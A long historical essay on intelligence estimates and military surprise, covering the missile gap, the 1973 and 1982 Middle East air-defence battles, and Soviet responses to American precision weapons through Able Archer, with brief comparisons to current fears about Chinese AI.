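Because analysts feared a surprise attack, a high estimate of Soviet missiles seemed the cautious choice. American bombers sat on unprotected bases, and the missiles in hardened sites that would reduce the danger were not due in large numbers until after 1961. Underestimating the Soviet force might leave the country open to attack, which seemed worse than wasting money because of an overestimate. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was so poor that "we would prefer to pass over it completely" and give no numbers, but he thought the threat was too serious to allow that.

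The forecasts also confused how many missiles the Soviets could have with how many they were likely to have. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the method to make the gap disappear, and they questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, at length. In June 1961 the head of State Department intelligence, Roger Hilsman, proposed giving both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had, which would have let readers see how much of a forecast came from caution.

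The supposed gap was also the difference between two forecasts, one of Soviet missiles and one of American missiles. American plans and launch failures were fairly well known. Bird and Bird think the real gap favoured the United States by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. On 5 February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. In June, Inlow and a colleague accepted this as fact in a paper for their superiors. Khrushchev was doing what Handel called inflating a state's strength. It worked because the missile did exist, Soviet rockets kept doing impressive things in space, and foreigners couldn't travel around the country to look for launch sites.

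Khrushchev's bluff hid a real weakness. The Soviet Union had perhaps 150 heavy bombers and no good way to match American nuclear forces quickly. If the Americans believed he had a large missile force, Khrushchev could hope to deter them without buying hundreds of bad missiles. He could also hope to cut his conventional forces, and in January 1960 he announced that he would.

Khrushchev also hoped to use his new strength to get concessions over Berlin, but he got little. In late 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms for Germany. NATO held together and the deadline passed. The United States was alarmed about Soviet missiles, but it didn't give in, and the alarm led it to fund more missiles of its own.

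Part of the Soviet threat was real. By September 1961 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. This estimate had essentially not changed since their previous one, although they had been badly wrong about the missiles that could hit the United States.

### What Corona added

Until the summer of 1960, American analysts relied mainly on the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, for photographs of the Soviet interior. It took excellent pictures of the test ranges but covered only narrow strips of the country. Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of the political risk. After he allowed them again, the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960, before its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, could photograph suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson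 and Potter think the mission would have identified launch facilities at both, so its failure may have prolonged the error by many months.

Corona was a satellite that photographed the ground and dropped its film back to Earth in a capsule. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, yielded more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird. The pictures were less sharp, but coverage mattered more because analysts had to establish that a large missile force did not exist.

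A rough calculation shows why. A force of 150 launchers, in complexes of eight, needs about 19 complexes. If these were scattered at random over the likely areas and cameras had covered a tenth of those areas, the chance of missing all 19 would be about 14 percent, so finding none would be weak evidence that the force didn't exist. With half the areas covered, the chance would fall to about one in 500,000. These odds are only approximate, because real sites need railways and so aren't placed at random, and photo interpreters can overlook things. By September 1961 analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas, and had found five confirmed or possible complexes.

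In October 1960 a new missile exploded at the test range, killing the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. Unusual flights to the area, later launches and secret informants slowly led analysts to realize that the Soviets were testing a second type of ICBM. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. Parkinson and Potter don't think his word alone was enough, which seems right, since one man could be mistaken or a plant. But his report gave analysts a reason to question the assumption that the Soviets would widely deploy their first ICBM.

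Interpreters then firmly identified deployment complexes for the first time in the pictures from June and July 1961. They knew what to search for because the complexes looked much like installations at the test range. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers, with only the Air Force dissenting. The correction came nearly four years after the estimate of December 1957 and 13 months after the first Corona film.

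The analysts had also changed their method, and now counted complexes under construction and estimated how long each would take to finish. Their low estimate assumed eight complexes of eight launchers each, plus 10 launchers already in place, for a total of 74. Their high estimate assumed 12 such complexes and 25 existing launchers, for a total of 121. They rounded this to a forecast of 75–125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual figure of 91 fell within that range.

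### The cost of the mistake

After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and asked Congress for more missiles soon after he took office, before the September estimate. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 Titans and 41 submarines carrying 656 Polaris missiles. The head of Strategic Air Command had wanted some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, though that figure comes from Gresham's article in a popular history magazine and may be wrong.

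Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans in 1961 would have allowed a smaller American arsenal. That is partly an excuse, because his department settled the final size of the force after Corona satellites had shown how few missiles the Soviets had. By then, the false belief in a missile gap had led to programmes, contracts and a campaign promise, which a correct estimate was not enough to undo.

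Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles left the Soviet Union worse off than if he had kept quiet. In October 1961, during another crisis over Berlin, McNamara's deputy Roswell Gilpatric announced that the American forces that survived a Soviet surprise attack could still do at least as much damage as the attack had. Khrushchev now faced a much stronger rival that knew his real strength. In 1962 he secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, within range of the United States. He wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, but the missiles were also a quick way to narrow the real gap, which favored the United States, using weapons he already had in quantity.

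After that failed, the Soviet Union built ICBMs in earnest, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States. American analysts, who had earlier overestimated the Soviet force, now underestimated its growth. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, analysts making forecasts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. They could use satellites to count the launchers in place, but to forecast several years ahead they still had to guess what the leaders wanted.

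### The parallel with AI

Commentators had already called DeepSeek's R1 a "Sputnik moment" when two articles in October 2026 discussed the missile gap. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people misread what China can do when they fear it will win if America slows down. The Azerbaijani news site Minval relayed a Foreign Policy article arguing that Americans measure the wrong thing by comparing the best models, while China judges its success by how widely its factories and firms use AI. The article attributes the forecast of 500 missiles to the Air Force, though the same number appears in the joint estimate of December 1957.

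The parallel is a good warning against inferring a rival's strength from its resources, but the evidence about AI is different. American analysts in 1960 couldn't find a single deployed Soviet missile, whereas anyone with enough computing power can download and test a Chinese open-weight model. Analysts are more likely to repeat the old error with models that companies keep private and with AI adoption, which is the article's subject. The article cites a Chinese plan for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027, but acknowledges that the meaning of the figure is unclear. Treating that target as a forecast would be much like believing Khrushchev's claims about mass-producing missiles. The figure of 354,000 industrial robots installed by Chinese firms in 2025 is firmer evidence because it counts actual installations, although factory robots may have little to do with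 advanced AI.

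## Missiles in the Middle East wars of 1973 and 1982

Israeli officers knew before the war of October 1973 that Egypt and Syria had placed Soviet missiles opposite Israel's forces, but the missiles' effect still came as a shock. Israel had underestimated weapons it knew about, whereas American analysts in the missile-gap years had feared weapons that the Soviet Union had not deployed.

Egypt and Syria attacked together shortly before 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula, east of the Suez Canal, and Syria wanted to recover the Golan Heights. Israel had taken both in the Six-Day War of 1967. The attackers weren't ahead of Israel in military technology or skill. Israeli pilots shot down about 56 aircraft in air combat for each one they lost, and Israeli tank crews were much better shots at long range. According to the CIA's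 *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), Egyptian planners therefore looked for weapons that their less skilled soldiers could use to reduce those two advantages.

### The Sagger and the SA-6

The Sagger was a guided anti-tank missile that a two-man team could carry. The operator steered it through a thin wire that it trailed in flight. It reached about as far as an Israeli tank gun, roughly 3,000 metres, but took 20 to 30 seconds to get there. The operator had to guide it the whole way, so a tank crew that saw it coming could take cover or shoot at him to spoil his aim. The Sagger was also useless at close range, so Egypt used soldiers with the RPG-7, an unguided rocket with a range of a few hundred metres, to hit nearer tanks.

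The SA-6 was an anti-aircraft missile on a tracked vehicle. A radar pointed a beam at the aircraft, and the missile homed in on the reflection. Israel had no electronic countermeasures against it. Israeli pilots could handle the older SA-2, which reached above 60,000 feet, but Egypt had put both missiles in one belt along the Suez Canal with the SA-3, the shoulder-fired SA-7 and more than 2,000 guns. The radars used many frequencies, and no fighter could carry enough equipment to jam them all. Much of the difficulty came from this combination, since only about 10 of the 60 larger missile units in the belt were SA-6s.

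The belt also covered a strip at least 15 nautical miles deep on the Israeli side of the canal. Egyptian infantry could cross, dig in under this cover and wait for the Israelis to counterattack. The air defences would keep Israeli aircraft away while the infantry used missiles to stop the tanks.

### What Israel knew

Most of this was visible years in advance. The air defence belt was essentially complete by early 1971, though Egypt got its SA-6s later. Egyptian troops practised the crossing in full view of Israeli outposts, and by the end of 1971 the Israelis knew how it was supposed to work. That December they watched Egyptian engineers cut through a practice sand wall with water hoses. Israel had built its own sand wall along the canal, about 50 feet high, and expected it to delay heavy equipment for six to eight hours. In 1973 the hoses cut through most of it in two or three hours.

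Wire-guided missiles weren't new to the Israeli army either. It had owned the French SS-11 and had apparently retired it before the war.

Israeli officers therefore knew what a Sagger was, but they had not worked out what large numbers of them, fired by well-drilled infantry, would do to a tank charge. A spy or a photograph can reveal that a weapon exists, but understanding it means correctly predicting how the enemy will use it and how one's own forces will behave in response.

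Israel's expectations came from the 1967 war. Israeli tanks had charged Egyptian positions without infantry support, and the defenders often ran because they had nothing that could stop a tank at close range. The air force had destroyed most of Egypt's and Syria's aircraft in one morning, then stood in for artillery. Israeli commanders concluded that their methods needed little change. Over the next six years they quadrupled the bomb load their aircraft could carry but let the army run short of artillery. They also came to believe that Egyptian soldiers would not stand and fight, which gave them little reason to care what weapons the Egyptian infantry carried. The CIA thought Israeli propaganda, meant to demoralise Arab troops, had convinced many Israelis as well.

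The air force had a similar blind spot. The BESA Center's *The Yom Kippur War* describes a study by the Israeli General Staff's historians that focuses on Motti Hod, who commanded the air force until May 1973. The study found that the air force's operational plans ignored major changes in Egypt.

The Israeli navy did much better with the same kind of warning. A few months after the 1967 war, Egyptian boats sank one of its two destroyers with Soviet Styx missiles. The navy switched to small, fast missile boats. The boats' missiles had only about half the range of the Styx, so the crews learned to survive the approach by firing rockets full of chaff and heading straight at the incoming missile to present a smaller target. In 1973 the Arab navies fired about 50 missiles and hit nothing.

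The obvious difference is that the navy had suffered a humiliating loss, while the army and air force had won. The foreword to Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a US Army study, says that armies are often more willing to reform after a costly defeat than after a decisive victory.

### The losses of the first days

Small groups of Israeli tanks drove towards the canal on 6 and 7 October to rescue the garrisons of the outposts there. The Egyptians had expected this, because they knew the Israeli army never abandoned its men on principle, and had set ambushes. The CIA gives two counts of the damage. In one, about half of Israel's 293 tanks in Sinai were out of action within 36 hours. In the other, Israel lost the use of 150 to 160 of its 250 tanks there within 24 hours. Crews got many of them running again, some within hours. On 8 October a larger counterattack also failed, and an armoured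 battalion lost nearly all its tanks in an ambush.

Ariel Sharon, who commanded a division in Sinai, recalled in his memoirs that the look on retreating soldiers' faces was "not fear but bewilderment" (quoted in Doran, *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*).

Israel lost 32 aircraft over the Egyptian front in the first four days, or 1.69 for every 100 sorties. At that rate, an aircraft has about an even chance of surviving 40 sorties. Over the whole war, Israel lost 51 aircraft on each front, a total equal to more than a quarter of the 354 it had at the start.

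Early accounts exaggerated what the missiles destroyed. The CIA concluded that other tanks had hit at least three-quarters of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war. In a sample of 119 disabled tanks, Sagger anti-tank missiles had definitely destroyed eight and may have destroyed up to 29 more. The sample probably understates the missiles' effect because it leaves out tanks that crews repaired and tanks that Egypt captured. The CIA still attributed most of the losses in the first two or three days to anti-tank missiles. Egyptian air defences shot down Israeli aircraft at less than half the overall rate of 1967, despite having several times as many missiles and guns.

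But the air defences only had to protect the Egyptian army, and they did, mostly by limiting how Israeli pilots could attack rather than by shooting them down. The pilots found that they could cope if they stayed above 10,000 feet, but their bombs were much less accurate from that height. They almost gave up strafing and napalm, which require a long, low approach. They attacked the canal bridges for four days but never seriously interrupted the traffic.

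### How the Israelis recovered

The tank crews came up with the quickest countermeasures. Each group assigned one tank to watch for launches and warn the others, which then took cover or fired at the launch point to distract the missile's operator. Crews also tried shelling every place where a missile team might be hiding, but this wasted ammunition.

After the failure of 8 October, Israeli commanders stopped sending tanks forward alone. They held their line, let Egyptian armour come to them and fired at it from extreme range, where Egyptian troops had trouble bringing their anti-tank weapons forward. Within four or five days of the start of the war, according to the CIA, new tactics had reduced the missile threat to manageable proportions. The best one was old: infantry protected the tanks from missile teams, and the tanks protected the infantry from other tanks. (The infantry paid for its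 lack of practice. It had trained to ride along with the tanks, and it took heavier casualties than it might have when it had to fight on foot.)

On 14 October Egypt sent its armour east towards the Sinai mountain passes and lost more than 200 tanks in a day. The following night Sharon's division began crossing the canal westward. Israeli ground troops then destroyed many of the missile batteries on the Egyptian side, which let the air force support them properly. By the final ceasefire on 24 October, they had cut off Egypt's Third Army.

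Israel also adopted the weapon that had surprised it. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the army had captured many Saggers and added them to its tank corps.

The air force recovered less well than the tanks. From 10 October its loss rate on the Egyptian front fell to 0.29 per 100 sorties, largely because it stopped attacking the bridges. It never broke down the Syrian air defences. It lost aircraft over Syria at three times the rate it did over Egypt, because it had to fly into the most dangerous areas to help stop the Syrian advance.

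### The Bekaa Valley, June 1982

The Israeli air force started work on a way to destroy missile batteries as soon as the 1973 war ended, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Operation Mole Cricket 19*. It used the results more than eight years later, when Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982. Syria had moved missile batteries into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley the year before. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, there were 19 of them, armed with SA-3, SA-6 and newer SA-8 missiles.

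Israel attacked on the afternoon of 9 June. It first sent over decoy drones that looked like fighters on radar. The Syrian crews switched on their own radars to shoot at the drones, which revealed the radars' positions and frequencies. Israel could then jam the radars or attack them with missiles that home in on their beams, while ground-launched missiles and aircraft hit the batteries. Radar planes and drones kept commanders informed throughout. About 100 Israeli aircraft were in the air at the attack's peak.

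The details are still classified, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19*, and published counts of the destroyed batteries differ. The newspaper reports that 15 of 19 were destroyed within two hours. MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, puts the number at 17, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) reports that all 19 were destroyed without an Israeli loss. The encyclopedia entry gives 29 of 30. Syria also sent up about 100 fighters to defend the batteries and its troops. *Airpower in 20th Century* puts Syrian losses in three days of air combat at about 90 aircraft, against none for Israel, and MiGFlug puts them at 82. All the accounts describe the near-total destruction of a system like the one that had held off the Israeli air force in 1973.

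Syria and its Soviet suppliers had drawn too much confidence from that earlier success. A Czech official quoted in the Jerusalem Post recalled a theory that the West could not withstand Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, which the battle disproved. The 1973 war had never really supported that theory, because Israel had entered it without countermeasures against the SA-6 and had taken many of its losses in desperate attacks during the first days. Israeli ground forces had also shown that the batteries were vulnerable once attackers reached them.

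The Syrians had dug their batteries in and tied them to a central command network. The SA-6 was built to move, and an enemy can spend months planning an attack on a battery that stays put. A central network helps batteries share targets, but an enemy can jam it.

The Israeli methods were already known. American aircraft had used jamming and radar-homing missiles in Vietnam, mostly to suppress missile crews while the bombers got past. The Israelis combined these methods with drones and up-to-the-minute information to destroy a whole network at once. Syria could have known about every part of the attack and still not foreseen the result, much as Israel had not foreseen what Egypt would do with the Sagger.

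The victory gave Israel control of the air over Lebanon, but the invasion turned into a long conflict with mixed results.

### Finkel's case for recovery over prediction

Meir Finkel, who commanded Israeli armoured units, uses the 1973 war as evidence for a general theory in *On Flexibility* (2011). He argues that armies rely too much on intelligence and forecasts of the next battlefield, and that this generally doesn't work. An enemy hides, misleads and changes his plans in response to yours, so even a correct forecast can go out of date. Israel Defense's *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel*, a notice of the book, adds that efforts to predict the next battlefield have made surprise more likely. Finkel wants armies to prepare to recover quickly from surprises they fail to predict. This requires a doctrine that allows for several ways of fighting, units and equipment that commanders can recombine,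 commanders who can improvise, and a fast way to spread lessons from one unit to the rest.

The Israeli and Egyptian armies were both surprised during the 1973 war and had days to adapt, but only the Israelis did. Israeli reservists went to war in tanks they had never seen, with crewmates they had never met. They could do this because they were well trained and every tank of a given type had the same layout. The Egyptians were surprised in turn when the Israelis crossed the canal. On 18 October, Cairo radio was still claiming that seven Israeli tanks had crossed and withdrawn, while a second Israeli division was on its way over. The Egyptian high command took several days to grasp the size of the crossing and never brought a major force against it.

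Better warning would not necessarily have helped Israel. Israel Hayom's *Not by intelligence failure alone* (2020) cites Jackie Even, the deputy commander of Sharon's division, whose account suggests that the first battles might have gone no better if the army had deployed in time. More tanks at the canal might have driven into the same ambushes. An official Israeli inquiry, however, concluded that properly placed armour could have stopped or badly disrupted the crossing. Even's account is more convincing about the tank charges, because commanders were still sending unsupported tanks forward on 8 October, two days into the war, when earlier warning no longer mattered.

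Finkel's theory explains less well why Israel had those days. Distance helped, because the Sinai passes were 30 to 50 kilometres behind the canal and Israel could lose the first battles there without losing any of its own towns. Reserves also arrived quickly, with most of two armoured divisions near the canal within 24 to 36 hours. But Israel got most of its time from Egypt's plan, which was to take a strip about ten kilometres deep and then stop for several days while the Israelis wore themselves out attacking it. This "operational pause" lasted until 14 October, and the Israelis used it to learn, repair tanks and defeat Syria.

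Egypt might have reached the passes if it had driven for them on 7 October instead of pausing, when Israel had perhaps 100 to 150 working tanks in Sinai. But Egypt's two armoured divisions were still on the far side of the canal, and its infantry would have had to leave its prepared ambushes and much of its air cover. The attack of 14 October failed partly for that reason, though by then the Israelis were far stronger. Israel could therefore probably still have recovered from an earlier attack, but with much heavier losses. Egypt's missiles made it very strong on the defensive but gave it little help in advancing further, so the pause was not just a matter of luck or timidity.

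On the Golan, Israel stopped the Syrians within about a day, with no pause in the fighting and very little room. This is weaker evidence for Finkel than it looks, because the Syrians attacked mainly with tanks and used anti-tank missiles much less, so the Israeli tank crews were mostly fighting the kind of battle they had trained for.

Syria had only hours to respond in the Bekaa Valley. A more flexible army might have saved a few batteries by switching off radars or moving launchers, but only if it already had those habits. It could not have worked out what was happening, devised a response and taught it to 19 crews in one afternoon. Flexibility helps only if a force survives long enough to use it, and this is easy to understate in a theory based on armies that recovered.

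How long a force needs to adapt also depends on the countermeasure. Israeli tank crews needed new habits, which they could learn in days with the equipment they had, while the air force needed new equipment and a new plan, which took years. The military historian Con Crane describes a case in between. When Soviet-built MiG-15 jets appeared over Korea in November 1950, the United States already had a fighter that could match them, the F-86. It rushed F-86s to Korea, including 60 it took back after selling them to Canada, but within a year the MiGs had still forced American bombers to stop flying in daylight.

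Finkel also contrasts recovery with prediction too sharply. Two of Israel's most one-sided successes, the naval battles of 1973 and the Bekaa Valley, came from years of preparation against particular missiles. He could fairly reply that both missiles had already hurt Israel, so the planners were studying a known threat. Prediction is therefore useful but limited, since it works best against weapons that have already done damage.

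In *AI Singularity and the Growing Risk of Surprise*, Finkel (2020) cites a warning from the analyst Elsa Kania that the Chinese military may use AI to help commanders make decisions "at machine speed". An enemy who could do that would be less likely to stop for a week and give his opponent time to learn.

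## The Soviet Union and American precision weapons, 1977–1991

The Soviet Union had more than ten years to respond to the American programme, while Syria had one afternoon to respond to the Israeli attack in the Bekaa Valley. The American programme used similar methods to the Israeli attack on a much larger scale. The Soviet Union couldn't match it, even though the chief of its General Staff understood what the Americans were doing and wrote about it in public.

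### The second offset

In the mid-1970s the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had far more tanks in Europe than NATO did. The United States had once planned to offset NATO's smaller armies with nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union could now retaliate in kind, so a threat to use them against a tank invasion had become hard to believe. Harold Brown, who became defence secretary in 1977, and William Perry, his head of research, turned to American electronics instead. People now call their programme the second offset, because nuclear weapons were the first.

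Guida's *Surprise! Strategies for Successful Military Advantages and Family Festivities* lists the main parts of the American program: new surveillance systems, precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft, and communication and navigation from space. They were most useful together. In an experimental project called Assault Breaker, engineers worked on an aircraft that would stay well behind the front and track tank columns by radar. A ground station would send the columns' positions to a missile, which would release smaller munitions that homed in on individual tanks. The Soviet army planned to attack in successive waves, so NATO could hope to destroy the second wave while it was still on the road.

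Stealth was a way to get aircraft through Soviet air defences. The F-117's flat panels reflected radar beams away from the radar that sent them, and its coating absorbed some of the energy. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft grows only with the fourth root of the aircraft's echo, so designers have to cut the echo 10,000-fold to cut the distance tenfold. A radar that detects an ordinary bomber at 200 kilometres would then detect the stealth aircraft at 20, which leaves gaps in a continuous belt of radars. The first F-117 unit became operational in October 1983, and the Air Force didn't admit the aircraft existed until 1988.

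Guida repeats an adage that "you cannot classify physics". The theory behind stealth came from the Soviet Union, so the Americans could hardly hide it from the Soviets. But they could hide how well their version worked, because a rival would have found it nearly impossible to measure a secret aircraft's radar echo accurately.

### Ogarkov's warning

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov became chief of the Soviet General Staff in January 1977. On Victory Day, 9 May 1984, the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* ("Red Star") published his warning about new Western non-nuclear weapons, including automated systems that find and destroy targets. In the English version in *The Fab visualizations*, he wrote that they could increase the destructive potential of conventional weapons "by at least an order of magnitude", bringing them closer, "so to speak", to weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness.

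The comparison makes sense because accuracy can replace explosive power. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its yield, so a weapon that lands ten times closer needs only a thousandth of the explosive. By this rule, a one-ton bomb that misses by three metres does roughly as much damage to its target as a 300-kiloton warhead that misses by 200 metres. The warhead would also devastate everything for kilometres around, so the two are equivalent only against a single bridge, bunker or runway. But to stop an invasion, an army mostly needs to destroy targets like these.

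Such weapons threatened the whole Soviet plan for a war in Europe. Ogarkov thought any limited use of nuclear weapons would lead to catastrophe, so from about 1977 Soviet planners had prepared to fight a large conventional war with a reasonable chance of staying conventional. They needed to move masses of armour quickly, and the Americans were learning to destroy it before it reached the front. Soviet officers analysed the change so well that American strategists later took the idea of a "revolution in military affairs" partly from their writings.

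### Why the Soviet Union couldn't follow

Ogarkov blamed the economy. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later published a conversation in which Ogarkov told him that small children in America played with computers, while the Soviet defence ministry didn't have them in every office. He said his country would never catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political one. The Soviet government did not want ordinary people to have computers, which made it harder to train programmers.

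Around 1970 the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's computers, and its spies collected Western chips for its engineers to imitate. By the time a Soviet factory could produce a copy, Western firms were making more advanced chips. They were doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, so chips from a country six years behind would have an eighth as many.

Copying had worked much better for the atomic bomb, because a small number of bombs was enough to change the Soviet Union's position. An army that relies on precision weapons needs thousands of them, all with reliable electronics. It also needs computers, and people who can use them, at every level of command. Stealing a chip doesn't give a country the experience it needs to run a factory where most of the chips work.

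The General Staff also had limited control over what Soviet industry built. The heads of the arms industry had more say over the type of weapons and especially the quantity. It was easier for them to keep making familiar products such as tanks, although more tanks were a poor answer to weapons that destroyed tanks. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a Soviet arms build-up in 1983. Procurement rose by 5 to 10 percent, apparently at the expense of civilian goods, and some vehicle plants switched from tractors to tanks. One of them, at Chelyabinsk, had not produced tank chassis since the Second World War.

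In September 1984, four months after the article, Ogarkov lost his post. According to Fandom's *Nikolai Ogarkov*, the article triggered his removal, but Soviet leaders also feared his growing power and his ties to Grigory Romanov, a rival of Mikhail Gorbachev. His next book, in 1985, made the same case more forcefully. He understood the American lead but could not get the country's leaders and industrialists to reorganise the economy in response.

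### The KGB's score

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, built a computer model to express the country's position as a number. It modelled the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political strength. The Board reports that the model contained about 40,000 weighted items, which the KGB reportedly chose from the factors it thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

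In the model, the United States had a fixed value of 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, and wanted 70 for a comfortable margin. Some at first expected technological progress to raise the Soviet score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

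The Board also had a report that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. That would have been von Neumann's argument for preventive war, made by the side that was losing ground. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had based any plans on the score, and could not tell how much the score influenced its thinking. The Board suspected that the leaders found a number persuasive because nearly all had trained as engineers.

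A single score was a bad measure of whether the country was in danger. The factors that decided a long industrial war in the 1940s are little help in judging whether a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Board cites American simulations in which the Soviet Union, caught by surprise, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plan required. That is still about 1,500, more than the entire American stockpile of 1953. Ogarkov himself wrote in September 1983 that the defender would always have enough left to cause "unacceptable damage", and that "only suicides" would gamble on a first strike.

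Soviet leaders had reason to worry about whether they could give the order to retaliate. In a surprise attack, they might have had no more than ten minutes to decide. By Soviet calculations, the new American Pershing II missiles, which NATO began deploying in West Germany in late 1983, cut the warning time for Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources gave the missile a range of 2,500 kilometres, but the actual range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader who would most likely have had to decide, was seriously ill that autumn and died the following February.

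### RYAN and Able Archer

In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The operation became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a CIA study, divides the resulting war scare into a largely hidden phase from 1981 and a more visible one from 1983.

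The indicators included troop movements and nuclear maintenance, as well as blood drives, full car parks at government offices and the mass slaughter of livestock. Officers at the KGB's London station didn't believe an attack was near, but they sent whatever they found because headquarters kept asking. In 1984 headquarters praised them for a report on a local campaign for blood donors. The Board describes a cycle in which leaders' worries led to more reports, which worried them further. Readers in Moscow couldn't tell how much of the growing file was real evidence of an attack and how much had been sent only because headquarters asked for it.

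From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practise the release of nuclear weapons. (A letter in *Survival*, reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017), corrects a historian who dated it 2 to 11 November.) NATO held such exercises every year. This time it used new message procedures, and the script took its forces from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert.

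The Soviet reaction was unusual. The Board reports more than 36 intelligence flights, a halt to other flying from 4 to 10 November, and the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the alert and advised against raising American readiness. The exercise ended, and the Soviet forces stood down.

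### The dispute over how close war came

The Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how deeply. American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that fought for 12 years to get the Board's report released, treats the report as proof that the war scare was real. Other writers go further and claim that the exercise nearly started a nuclear war.

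The historian Simon Miles makes the strongest case against them in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries. He traces the claim of a near-war mainly to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. The documents Gordievsky smuggled out prove that RYAN existed but don't connect it to Able Archer. Miles also notes that senior Soviet officials don't mention the exercise in their memoirs, while several Russian sources treat the downing of a Korean airliner that September as the most dangerous event of the period.

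Miles finds that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had yet to be made. The services finished their list of 292 indicators only in 1986. The East German spymaster Markus Wolf called the project a "burdensome waste of time".

This is hard to reconcile with the Board's description of a working computer model that sent the Politburo a score every month. The KGB may have had two systems, an older model of the overall balance and an unfinished one for warning of an attack. Or the Board's informants, whose names censors removed from the published report, may have exaggerated. The scores of 45 and 40 may therefore be unreliable, but in both accounts Soviet officials believed the balance was moving against them.

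Miles is more convincing on the narrower question of whether Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack, because his documents come from the Soviet side. But the state of the KGB's computers doesn't explain why Soviet units moved nuclear weapons and grounded aircraft. Local commanders could have taken these steps as precautions without their leaders expecting war. Many Russian files remain closed, so new evidence could still change these conclusions.

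Miles also quotes Andropov telling the head of the East German secret police in July 1981 that the Americans were not willing to start a war, but wanted superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". When Warsaw Pact defence ministers met in late 1983, they discussed Western superiority in detail, but never the possibility that NATO might strike first. On this evidence, Soviet leaders were less afraid of an imminent attack than of a future in which they would have to give in.

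American officials had trouble distinguishing the two fears from each other and from propaganda. The National Security Archive recounts that President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just "huffing and puffing". In a December 1983 document published by the Archive, CIA analysts wrote that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'". According to a later CIA history, most of the information about the KGB's alert came from the British, who protected Gordievsky's identity, and it was fragmentary and ambiguous.

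The Board thought analysts should have rated each explanation on both how likely it was and how much damage would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Propaganda might have been the most likely explanation in 1984, but if the fear was real, ignoring it could have led to nuclear war, so the less likely explanation deserved precautions too. This is good advice for any country in the lead, because it knows it doesn't intend to attack and easily assumes its rival knows this too.

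Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, largely accepts Miles's account, but points out that Reagan's belief in the scare helped lead him to seek a more stable relationship with Moscow. Torigian also questions how much a routine exercise can reveal about the risk of war. He finds the false alarm of September 1983 more informative. A Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the report was wrong.

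### The Gulf War and the limits of the lead

The weapons got their first large test against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The American-led coalition attacked on 17 January 1991. F-117s bombed Baghdad on the first night, and Iraq didn't shoot one down during the war. Prototype radar aircraft developed from Assault Breaker tracked moving Iraqi vehicles. Much of what Iraq used was Soviet-made, so Soviet officers could see how their own equipment might have fared.

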